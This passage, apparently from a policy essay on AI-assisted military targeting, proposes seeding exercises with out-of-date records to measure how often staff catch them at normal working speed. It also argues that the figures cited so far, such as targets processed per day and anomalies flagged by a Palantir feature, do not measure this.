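The evaluation teams in the second recommendation could instead plant out-of-date records among the targets in an exercise and measure what share of them the staff catch when working at their usual speed. The figures that the military and its supporters have cited so far, such as the 20-person team, the 1,000 targets in a day and the anomalies that Palantir's new feature has caught, do not measure this.
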